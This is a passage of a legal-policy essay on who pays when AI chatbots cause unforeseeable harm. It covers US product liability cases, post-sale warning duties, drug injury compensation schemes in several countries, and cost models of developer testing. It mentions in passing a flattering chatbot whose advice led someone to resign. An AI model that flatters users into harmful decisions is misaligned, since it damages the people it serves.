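In *Brown*, a California case, women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, said it had injured them in the womb. The court decided that makers of prescription drugs are not strictly liable for a drug's design and must warn only of dangers they knew of or that science could reasonably have revealed when they supplied the drug. The judges reasoned that holding a drug back until science advanced might make it safer, but patients would go without it in the meantime. OpenAI makes a similar case for gradual release.

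The court also feared that strict liability would make medicines unaffordable. It cited a childhood vaccine whose price rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, including $8 for an insurance reserve. But it conceded that the increase happened while almost every state followed the more lenient rule in comment k. The price rise is therefore evidence that lawsuits in general are expensive, but it is weak evidence of how much strict liability would add.

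*Brown* relied on a distinction between medicines, which can save lives, and products such as lawnmowers and perfume. Three years later, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the Supreme Court of California applied the same knowledge requirement to asbestos, and so to products generally. Justice Stanley Mosk, who had written *Brown*, objected that he had meant it to create only a narrow exception for drugs.

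The *Anderson* rule is still stricter than negligence. If scientists already knew of a danger, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its tests had found nothing or that a reasonable company would have decided against a warning. But the knowledge has to be "generally recognized and prevailing". In the EU, Advocate General Tesauro thought one isolated researcher's warning could be enough. A German court might therefore treat a chatbot failure as known even if a Californian court would not.

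### What the Third Restatement settled

The Institute replaced section 402A in 1998 with the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. It kept fully strict liability only for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, as when a factory forgets to tighten a screw. For a design defect, the injured person has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, as FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains. A manufacturer must also warn of the risks that remain if it knows of them or could reasonably foresee them, according to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*

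This made foresight the standard rule for designs and warnings. Massachusetts, which had cited *Beshada* with approval in 1984, adopted the foresight rule for warnings in 1998 in a case about silicone breast implants. Its highest court held that a manufacturer need not warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale, according to Casebriefs' *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*. Not every state accepted every part of the new approach. New Hampshire's highest court declined in 2001 to require proof of an alternative design, partly because the requirement could prevent people with good claims from winning.

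### Testing the rare-failure case

Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean both what anyone could have known about a danger and what anyone could have built to avoid it. In *Beshada*, the court rejected the argument that a danger had been unknowable, but left open whether a manufacturer could argue that a safety device had not yet been feasible. The difference matters for the chatbot that gives a dangerous dose once in 2 million conversations.

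The arguments about knowledge are much like those under the EU's development-risk defence. In 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court described a danger as knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with tests available at the time. The developer could have found this fault by marking 6 million conversations for $30 million, so the fault was knowable by that definition. The test in *Feldman* was instead what information was "reasonably available or obtainable", which allows cost to be considered. A New Jersey jury might excuse the developer for not spending $30 million, but probably not for refusing to spend $60,000 on replaying 12,000 dosage conversations.

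The argument about design is better for the patient. She needs to prove only that wrong doses were a foreseeable risk of chatbots and that a feasible design would have reduced it, not that anyone could have found this particular fault. One such design might check every dose against a medicines database. About 20,000 of the chatbot's 10 million daily conversations concern dosage, so at one cent per check this would cost $200 a day. The fault injures someone about every 20 days, which at $40,000 per hospital stay costs an average of $2,000 a day. If the database existed and the check worked, a jury could easily find the alternative design reasonable. The patient would have a harder time if her only alternative was a chatbot that refused to discuss medicines at all, because thousands of people a day would lose useful answers.

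A patient harmed by a chatbot could have another argument even if nobody could have foreseen the danger. California also treats a product as defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and Justice Allen Broussard argued in his separate opinion in *Anderson* that a manufacturer's knowledge is irrelevant to that test. He cited a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from normal use of a tampon and did not have to prove that the danger was knowable. The court had refused to use the test for prescription drugs because patients get their expectations from a doctor. A chatbot talks directly to the patient, so the test fits it better. However, California has since confined the test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience, and the developer would point to its notices that the chatbot makes mistakes.

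The patient could also call the answer a manufacturing defect. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and an answer recommending a lethal dose departs from them, much as an exploding bottle departs from its maker's design. The developer would reply that every user gets the same model, so there is no faulty unit. But chatbots choose their words partly at random, so someone else who asked the same question might have received a safe answer, just as other bottles from the same factory might be sound. If a court accepted the patient's argument, it would not matter how careful the developer had been or what it had known.

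The table applies these tests to Anna and Ben from the earlier example. Anna was injured before a doctor first reported the fault on day 20, and Ben was injured after. The table is based on the assumptions that the chatbot is a product, that nobody could have found the fault before day 20, and that each conversation counts as a new supply.

| Test | Anna (day 10) | Ben (day 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight test | Yes | Yes |
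| Knowledge test, New Jersey | No, if the developer proves that it could not have known | Probably |
| Knowledge test, California | No | Only if one doctor's report counts as recognised knowledge |
| Consumer expectations | Possibly | Possibly |
| Reasonable alternative design | Yes, if a feasible check would have prevented the error | Yes, on the same condition |

### Whether a chatbot is a product

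US law, unlike EU law from December 9, does not reliably treat software as a product. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung found in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts usually did not consider software a product unless it was part of a physical object.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot came a year later in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as an alleged component supplier.

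This distinction works well for a missing age check but poorly for a wrong dose, which is both a software fault and a piece of text. The EU had a similar problem with the newspaper column about horseradish. An American federal appeals court faced it in 1991 in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, after two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book, but suggested that it might cover software that fails to do its job.

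Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In California, the parties to the coordinated ChatGPT cases were still disputing the question at the start of December 2026. Earlier rulings on social media are divided. In 2023 a federal judge in Oakland considered each feature of the apps separately and let some product claims proceed, while a state judge in Los Angeles rejected strict product liability but allowed negligence claims.

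Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that courts can handle AI by applying established general rules, and that special statutes tend to be premature and to favour large companies. *Garcia* partly supports this, since the judge needed no new statute. But the case settled, and as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts may take many years to work out a rule.

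In 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The project will produce Principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures, because there were too few court decisions about AI to restate. Judges deciding cases about unknown failures may rely on the Principles as earlier judges relied on comment k.

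Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less for unforeseeable failures than one might expect. If it is a service, the patient has to prove negligence, and if it is a product, her design and warning claims in most states still depend on what was foreseeable. Calling it a product would mainly help her sue the deployer, avoid a contract's liability cap, and use consumer-expectation or manufacturing-defect arguments.

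### Benavides v. Tesla

A car is clearly a product, even when the failure involves its software. Tesla introduced its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in 2015, called it a beta version, and improved it with data from customers' cars. This is close to iterative deployment, except that other road users share the risk.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla blamed the driver alone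 and said that no car of the time could have prevented the crash, which is an argument about feasible design. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, federal accident investigators had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The danger was therefore known, and a software limit on where Autopilot worked was at least a plausible alternative design. The jury did not have to decide who pays for an unforeseeable danger, and its verdict does not bind other courts. But the verdict shows that a company cannot count on a beta label or a careless user to protect it from liability to a bystander.

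In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States by sending them a software update with stronger alerts for inattentive drivers. The update could protect people on the road afterwards, but it came more than four years too late for Benavides Leon and Angulo.

### Warning and correcting after release

Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a seller to warn people after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk, and must be able to identify people who are probably unaware of it and give them a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

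In 2003 the family of someone who had died in a fall from the back of a Textron golf car asked the company to put a warning there. Textron did not do so until 2008. In the meantime, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of one at a New Hampshire racetrack. The only warning was on the dashboard. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state would adopt section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which covers failure to warn after a sale, and let his wife present that claim at trial.

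Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, reports that even James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the professors who drafted the Third Restatement, called this duty "timeless" and a "monster duty". A company may have no idea who now owns a toaster it sold 20 years ago.

Most of that objection disappears for a hosted chatbot, because the developer knows its account holders, can show them a notice, and sees how they use the model. Unlike a toaster company, it can also search its records for the people a fault has affected. Suppose it learns of the dosage fault on day 20, after the chatbot has given about 100 dangerous answers. Some of those patients may not have taken the dose yet, and the developer can contact them directly, at least if they have accounts and have not deleted their chats. *Feldman* supports a duty to do so, because the court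 expected Lederle to tell the doctors it had already supplied as soon as it knew of the danger.

The developer should not be able to postpone the duty by ignoring its records. According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's current rule applies "irrespective of when the knowledge is or could have been acquired", so it also covers what the developer could have learned. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download is more like the toaster company, since it may not know who has a copy.

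The law is weaker on requiring sellers to correct faults. Under section 11 of the Third Restatement, a seller has to recall a product only if a government order requires it or the seller has volunteered to, and it must then use reasonable care. This rule makes sense for machines that owners would have to send back, but little sense for a chatbot, because correcting the model is often easier than warning millions of people. Courts could reach a better result by treating each conversation as a new supply, so that a developer that leaves a known fault in place is responsible for every later injury. The New Jersey court took a similar view of any further damage that Declomycin may have done in 1963.

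These duties protect Ben and the patients whom the developer can still reach, but not Anna, who took her dose before anyone knew of the danger. In most states her best remaining claim would be that the developer could have built a safer chatbot by then.

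## How medicines handle harms discovered after approval

If an unknown side effect of the medicine, rather than a chatbot's advice about it, had injured Anna, she could expect compensation in several countries. Drug makers there pay for such injuries through insurance or a common fund, even if nobody could have foreseen them. Regulators expect a new medicine to have some side effects that its trials did not reveal, and they have built the most developed system of any industry for learning from a product's use.

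### From the first trial to the label

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company sends its animal data and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The trials then run in phases, and FDA's *Step 3* gives their usual sizes.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that go on to the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
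| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Varies | Does not apply |

Phase 1 looks for a dose that people can tolerate, phase 2 gathers more data on side effects, and phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits patients. If the pass rates for the three phases apply in succession, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

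Drug trials are a form of staged release with the stages fixed in advance. The company gives the drug to more people only after a smaller group has taken it under medical supervision, and every participant has agreed to take something experimental. But even the largest group is small. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that it affects no more than about one person in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of causing no deaths in a trial of that size. If approved, it would kill about 100 of its first million patients.

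In the EU, the European Commission or a national authority approves a new medicine, and the company must keep monitoring it afterwards, according to The Legal 500's *Germany Life Sciences*. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the company or the regulator. An American company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that is missing from the label. Each report shows only that someone took the drug and later fell ill. Regulators therefore look for illnesses that turn up unusually often with one drug, and they can ask for a larger study.

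When regulators confirm a danger, they usually change the label and leave the drug on sale. Japan's health ministry ordered new precautions for 168 drug ingredients in the 2025 fiscal year, according to a ministry paper on WIC-net. The ministry did not revoke or restrict any approvals between 2022 and 2025.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks. Merck had designed Vioxx to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. To test this, it compared the two drugs in a further trial of about 8,000 patients, and the results appeared in 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The Vioxx label did not mention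 the finding until April 2002.

Merck gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events struck 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. That was about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. A doctor with 30 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra case in about five years, and would have had little reason to blame the drug, because people their age have heart attacks anyway. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

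In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. Claimants had to provide records showing that they had a heart attack or stroke shortly after receiving the drug. Some had been waiting for eight years.

The drug's danger was unknown when the FDA approved it, suspected by 2000 and known by 2004. Under the foresight rule that most American states apply, a patient who had a heart attack in 1999 had a weaker claim than one who had a heart attack in 2003, although the same drug may have caused both. The first people harmed by a chatbot's hidden fault are in a similar position, because they are injured before the fault is known.

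### Insurance during trials

Article 76 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Clinical Trials Regulation, requires each EU country to have a system that compensates clinical trial participants for any harm caused by taking part. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something similar, but it must be appropriate to the risk, and the sponsor (usually the drug company) must use it. Countries can't demand additional cover for low-intervention trials, such as a comparison of two established drugs, if an existing scheme already covers the possible harm. American federal law imposes no general duty to compensate participants, though for riskier trials the consent form has to say whether compensation is available.

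The European cover is for trial participants only. An EU proposal would have extended it to third parties and the environment, but GDV, the German insurers' association, asked lawmakers to leave Article 76 as it was, or at least to define the new terms if they changed it. Whether the cover includes third parties matters for AI because some of the people a model harms will never have heard of the test.

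Trial insurance would be cheap against the failures that developers worry about least. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with the dosage fault offers it to 1% of its users for a week and insures them. They hold about 700,000 conversations, so the fault produces 0.35 dangerous answers on average. If one answer in 100 injures someone and a hospital stay costs $40,000, the expected cost is $140. An insurer would charge far more, because the policy would also cover every fault that neither the insurer nor the developer had thought of.

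### Germany's Medicines Act

For drugs already on sale, Germany's rules go further than the EU's general product liability rules. In 1976, in response to thalidomide, Germany made drug companies liable without fault. Section 84 of the Medicines Act applies when a medicine kills someone or substantially damages their health. The company pays if the patient used the drug as intended and its harmful effects exceed what is tolerable "in the light of current medical knowledge" (official translation, juris). It also pays if the harm came from a label or instructions that fell short of that knowledge.

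The Act has no development-risk defence. A company escapes the first kind of liability only if the facts indicate that the harm did not come from the drug's development or manufacture, for example because a pharmacy stored it badly. A danger that nobody could have discovered during development still comes from development, so the company pays. But the Act does not compensate every side effect. Doctors consider hair loss from a cancer drug tolerable given the drug's benefit. A painkiller that causes heart attacks is much harder to defend if other painkillers work equally well.

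The law also helps the patient prove the claim. If the medicine was capable of causing the injury in the circumstances, the court presumes that it did, unless something else could also have caused it. A second medicine usually doesn't count as an alternative cause, but smoking might, which would have been a problem for many Vioxx patients. The patient can also ask both the company and the regulator for information about known and suspected side effects. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) notes that this right goes well beyond the disclosure rules in the EU's new directive.

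In return, the company's liability is limited to €600,000 per person, or €36,000 a year, and €120 million for everyone injured by the same medicine. If claims exceed the total, each person gets less. Two hundred people with the maximum claim would use up the €120 million. Under this limit, the roughly 4,000 German babies whom thalidomide injured would get about €30,000 each. A negligent company could owe more under ordinary law.

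The company must have cover up to these limits, either from an insurer or through a bank guarantee, and commits an offence if it sells a medicine without it. According to the law firm Luther, nearly all of this cover is insurance arranged through a pharmaceutical pool. For decades, German insurers have covered dangers that nobody had identified, although only up to a fixed sum and for products that a regulator has examined. This weakens the argument that insurers cannot cover such dangers.

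It is hard to measure whether the rule has hurt Germany's drug industry. Section 84 covers medicines distributed to consumers in Germany, wherever they were developed, but not German companies' sales abroad. The size of the German industry is therefore a poor measure of the rule's effect. A better sign of harm would be companies launching fewer drugs in Germany or launching them later. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, has repeatedly found the opposite, with new medicines reaching patients sooner in Germany than almost anywhere else in Europe. But Germany also pays for new drugs unusually quickly, which could hide a modest deterrent effect from the rule. The rule has clearly not driven companies away from the German market, but neither measure can rule out a smaller effect, such as a company dropping a risky drug early in its development.

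### The Nordic insurance schemes

Swedish drug companies set up their own insurance scheme in 1978, partly to head off legislation. It is still voluntary, but its members account for 99.7% of Swedish drug sales, according to Läkemedelsförsäkringen's *Remiss svar gällande Effektivare tillsyn över apotek, bättre skydd vid patientskador*, the insurer's 2024 response to a government inquiry. Patients can also sue under tort or product liability law, but Regeringskansliet's *Läkemedel och försäkringsskydd vid personskador* (2010), a Swedish government report, found the insurance better for them in several ways. Claiming is free, and the scheme covers injuries nobody could have foreseen, according to *Alla läkemedel i Sverige ska vara säkra att använda*, patient information from the pharmaceutical benefits agency, TLV.

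In 2024 the insurer's board raised the payment limit for one person from about 11.5 million to 20 million kronor (about $2 million), and the limit for a series of injuries of the same kind from 150 million to 200 million. It presented this as an advantage of a private scheme, because the legal limit for ordinary patient injuries had stayed at 11.5 million. The insurer says that Finland and Norway have copied the model. Norway made the insurance compulsory, while Denmark pays for drug injuries out of public money.

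Two problems the scheme has faced would also arise with AI. One concerns unapproved uses. The insurer covers a patient whose own doctor decides to prescribe a drug for a use the regulator has not approved. In 2018 it made clear that it would not cover such a use if a health authority recommended it to all its doctors, because the insurer had based its risk only on the regulator's assessment. It has since promised to cover these recommended uses too, if patients have no real alternative.

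The other problem was the covid-19 vaccine. In 2021 reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, refused to cover a series of injuries from it, and the Swedish insurer changed its limit. The government then proposed a law, set out in Regeringskansliet's *Statlig ersättning för personskada orsakad av vaccin mot sjukdomen covid-19*, under which the state would compensate people injured by the vaccine on equivalent terms to people injured by other drugs. The private scheme had worked for decades with drugs that different patients took at different times, but it could not fully cover one new product that most of the country took within a year. A single update to a popular chatbot can reach that many people.

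### Japan's relief fund

Japan started its relief fund in 1980 after two drug disasters, thalidomide and SMON, an outbreak of nerve damage caused by a stomach medicine. Matsuno (2023), in *Overview of the Relief System for Adverse Health Effects and Organizational Issues*, explains that quick relief required a scheme outside ordinary liability law. *The Japanese Postmarketing Adverse Event Relief System* (2016) traces the scheme to the acceptance that unpredicted harms are inevitable once a drug is on the market.

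The fund belongs to the PMDA, the agency that also reviews new drugs and monitors their safety. It pays when proper use of an approved drug leads to death, a serious disability or an illness that needs hospital treatment. It excludes some drugs, including certain cancer treatments. Benefits are limited to set kinds, such as medical expenses, disability pensions and funeral costs. The agency passes information from the claims to its safety staff, and when the same injury keeps appearing, it can warn doctors about how to use the drug.

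Every drug company in Japan pays 0.027% of its sales into a fund for people injured by medicines. A company whose drug caused an injury also pays an extra 25% of the benefits for that injury, according to an outline by the PMDA, Japan's drug regulator. The government pays half of the administrative costs. The PMDA's *令和６事業年度業務実績*, a set of figures for the 2024 fiscal year, records 1,421 claims. The fund granted 1,020 that year, refused 205 and paid out 2.33 billion yen, or about $15 million. It decided 88% of cases within six months, according to the PMDA. The number of claims is low for a country of about 124 million people, and many patients probably don't know the fund exists, even though the agency advertises it on television.

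### The American vaccine fund

The United States has a comparable programme only for vaccines. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming it had damaged their children's brains. Two of the three American makers stopped selling it, and one maker estimated that it might owe 200 times its yearly sales. Congress feared shortages and the return of the diseases, and wanted injured children to get money faster than the courts could provide it, so it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Later research found little evidence that the vaccine had caused lasting brain damage.

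A person who believes a vaccine has injured them files a petition against the government, and a specialist judge called a special master decides it. The petitioner does not have to prove fault. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If an injury meets these conditions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the petitioner has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The first people to suffer a new side effect always have to meet this harder test, because officials cannot list an injury before they know about it.

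A tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the awards, according to PolicyRisk, and is charged on combined vaccines once for each disease they prevent. Manufacturers have distributed about 300 million doses in a typical year, which at 75 cents each would bring in more than $220 million. The fund spent about $207 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

HRSA, the federal agency that runs the US vaccine injury compensation programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed 30,096 petitions by August 1, 2026. The programme had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360. More than 4,300 of the dismissals date from 2011 and 2012, when the court was clearing thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Petitioners had received about $5 billion and lawyers about $650 million. HRSA estimates that the programme compensates roughly one person per million doses, but the agency's own figures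 for 2006 to 2024 show 11,050 awards for 5.65 billion doses, or nearly two per million.

Critics think the programme has become too much like the lawsuits it replaced. Government lawyers contest many petitions, and a decision takes two to three years on average. The law allows no more than eight special masters. Payments for pain and suffering and for death are still capped at $250,000, the 1986 limit, which would have to be over $700,000 today to keep its value. About 60% of compensated cases end in a settlement in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards is not a reliable count of side effects.

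The Act also protects manufacturers. Its wording borrows from comment k, the American rule on unavoidably unsafe products. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Act bars every claim over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left no one to make manufacturers keep their vaccines up to date with the science.

A second American fund, for people harmed by emergency products such as covid-19 vaccines, shows how much the rules of proof affect who gets paid. People had filed 14,760 claims by June 1, 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Officials had decided 8,004 of them, of which they had denied 7,855 and paid 90. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they have only one year to file, they need strong scientific evidence, and the fund does not pay their lawyers.

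### Which of these conditions a frontier model meets

Drug approval limits how many people use a drug before anyone has examined the evidence. It also specifies what the drug is for, and the compensation schemes depend on this. The German Act covers intended use, the Japanese fund covers proper use, and the Swedish insurer follows the regulator's approval. A chatbot has no approved use, because neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing one. If the developer's terms said that the chatbot was not for medical advice, a fund with similar rules might reject Anna's claim, even though the developer knew that thousands of people a day asked it about doses. A fund for AI would have to define the uses it covers by what people foreseeably do with the model.

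Chatbot users also have no doctor to do what a prescriber does, which is to decide whether a drug suits a particular patient, record the dose and perhaps later report a side effect. A saved conversation is a better record than a prescription in one respect, because it contains the exact advice. But it doesn't show whether the person followed the advice or what happened next.

The developer of a hosted chatbot can contact account holders directly, whereas a drug company usually has no list of its patients. But the developer cannot do this for people who use the model without an account or through another company's app, and it may know nothing about third parties.

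Some AI injuries are easier to attribute than others. A poisoning soon after a chatbot recommended the dose could go on a list like the American one. A suicide after months of conversation is more like a heart attack after Vioxx, because some people in the same situation would have died anyway. Merck needed a randomised trial to distinguish the drug's effect from that background risk. An AI developer can run such a trial far more easily, by giving different versions of a model to randomly chosen users, but it doesn't see their medical records. Linking the trial data to those records, with the users' consent, could do more to identify injuries than changing the rules of proof.

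AI developers could be charged per conversation, as vaccines are taxed per dose, and the charge for small faults would be tiny. The dosage fault injures someone about every 20 days, and each injury costs $40,000, so a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would need to collect about one-fiftieth of a cent per conversation. A levy on revenue would be simpler, because many people use chatbots free. At the Japanese rate, a developer with $20 billion in annual sales would pay $5.4 million a year, enough to cover about seven faults of this size. But the vaccine tax works because the injury rate has been fairly steady over billions of doses. If an update made the dosage fault 100 times as common, the cost would rise from $2,000 to $200,000 a day until someone noticed the change.

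The table shows what lawmakers or developers would need to copy each scheme.

| Scheme | Who pays for an unforeseen injury | What a version for AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| EU trial insurance | The sponsor's insurer | A defined test period, and cover for third parties as well as users |
| German Medicines Act | The company, through compulsory cover up to a limit | A law without a development-risk defence, and a limit that insurers accept |
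| Swedish insurance | The companies jointly | Almost every developer as a member, and agreed rules on covered uses |
| Japanese fund | All companies, with an extra charge for the one responsible | A levy on revenue, and an agency able to judge causes from conversation records |
| American vaccine fund | Buyers, through a tax on each dose | A list of injuries and time limits, and a fairly steady injury rate |

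The Japanese model looks easiest to adapt, since it needs neither a list of injuries nor a price per dose, and the extra charge gives each company some reason to prevent harm. It could start with AI products that regulators already approve as medical devices, which have a stated use and usually involve a doctor. The American model is the hardest to justify, because Congress protected vaccine makers from lawsuits in exchange for the charge on each dose, at a time when companies were abandoning a vaccine that states required for school. Nobody has to use a chatbot, and developers are not leaving the market.

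All five schemes mainly cover physical and psychological injuries. None would have paid Hugging Face for its clean-up, the wholesaler for its lost orders or someone who resigned on a flattering chatbot's advice. Covering such losses would make a fund much more expensive and difficult to run. A hospital record can show that someone was poisoned, but no comparable record shows that a business would otherwise have made a sale.

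## How the liability rule changes what developers test and release

A compensation fund pays people after an injury, but a liability rule can also prevent some injuries, because a developer that expects to pay for them has a reason to test more before release. The strength of that reason depends on the rule, and some rules remove it.

### One test under different rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test for the flaw costs $2 million and finds it half the time if it is present, and a fix costs $1 million.

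Without the test, the expected harm is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. With the test, the developer always spends $2 million. There is a 5% chance that the test finds the flaw and the developer pays to fix it, which adds $50,000 on average. There is also a 5% chance that the test misses the flaw, which adds $5 million of expected harm. The expected total is $7.05 million, so the test is well worth running.

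A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm. The test cuts the developer's expected cost from $10 million to $7.05 million, so the developer runs it.

If the law excuses the developer for any flaw that nobody had found by the release date, the developer owes no damages whether or not it runs the test. Testing costs $2.05 million on average, so a developer that looked only at its costs would skip it. But if a developer forfeits the excuse by skipping a test that was worth running, skipping costs $10 million, while testing still costs $2.05 million because the law excuses a flaw that the test missed. The developer then runs the test, and the victims bear the remaining $5 million.

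The EU's development-risk defence should work more like the excuse that a developer can lose, because a flaw can hardly be called undiscoverable if an existing test had an even chance of finding it. But a court that considers cost would still have to decide whether $2 million was too much to expect the developer to spend.

Negligence depends on a similar judgment. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. Here the test and any fix cost $2.05 million and prevent $5 million of harm, so by Hand's standard a developer that skipped the test was careless. If the court instead looked at what other companies do, and none of them ran the test, the developer would probably owe nothing.

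Even a careless developer may avoid liability, because an injured person normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. A test that would have found the flaw exactly half the time does not meet that standard.

The table gives the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Without the test | With the test | Does the developer test? |
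|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 7.05 | Yes |
| Excuse for any flaw that nobody had found | 0 | 2.05 | No |
| Excuse that the developer forfeits by not testing | 10 | 2.05 | Yes |
| Negligence, if the court expects the test | 10 | 2.05 | Yes |
| Negligence, if the court does not expect the test | 0 | 2.05 | No |
| Negligence, if victims must prove that the test would have found the flaw | 0 | 2.05 | No |

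These figures leave out the loss of customers, which gives every developer some reason to test. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that a dissatisfied user can go to a competitor, while a third party has no such leverage. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey of the theory, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued from this difference in 2010 that the law should shift only third parties' losses to the company. That rule would help the victims in Tumbler Ridge but not a patient who asked a chatbot about a dose. The argument assumes that customers know roughly how dangerous a product is, but they have no way to tell which chatbots have a one-in-2-million fault.

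### Care, activity and information

Much of the theory behind these results comes from the economist Shavell, whose *Liability for Accidents* (2008) surveys how liability affects precautions, insurance and the cost of settling claims. If courts set the standard correctly, both negligence and strict liability lead a company to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a careful company still causes some harm, and under negligence the victims bear it, so the company may do too much of the risky activity.

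*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. He puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the choice careless. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth the extra risk.

For a developer, the activity level is mainly how many people get the model and for which uses. In the worked example, $5 million of expected harm remains after the test. If the developer would earn $3 million from the release after paying for its tests, it releases the model under negligence, because it has met its duty of care. Under strict liability it would lose $2 million on average, so it holds the model back until it can make the model safer or charge more.

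Under strict liability, a developer that expects a model to earn it $3 million and cause $5 million of harm will delay the release. Whether the delay is good depends on how much the model is worth to users beyond the price they pay. If that extra value is $1 million, the benefits total $4 million, which is less than the harm, and the developer is right to wait. If it is $4 million, the benefits total $7 million, and strict liability has blocked a release that would have done more good than harm. Much of the current dispute over AI liability is about which case is more common.

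Starting with a small release also lowers the activity level. Suppose a fault injures one person a day at full release, and investigators need 30 days after the first injury to find the cause. Full release harms about 31 people, while a release to a tenth of the users harms about four. A strictly liable developer avoids paying for the other 27 injuries, so it has a reason to start small. But the saving disappears if investigators need a certain number of cases instead of a certain number of days. If nobody can see the pattern until 20 people are hurt, the smaller release still injures 20 people, over a period ten times as long.

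Shavell extended the analysis from precautions to knowledge in a 1992 article, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. A strictly liable company investigates a risk whenever the harm it expects to avoid exceeds the cost of investigating. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether courts treat failing to investigate as careless. If a court considers only whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, the company has little reason to learn more.

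The hindsight test that New Jersey applied to asbestos also gives developers a reason to look for flaws early, because ignorance at the time of release is no excuse. Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1997) examines how the test affects manufacturers, with asbestos as the main example. Unlike under strict liability, though, a company owes nothing if its decision still looks reasonable at trial, which can tempt it to gamble.

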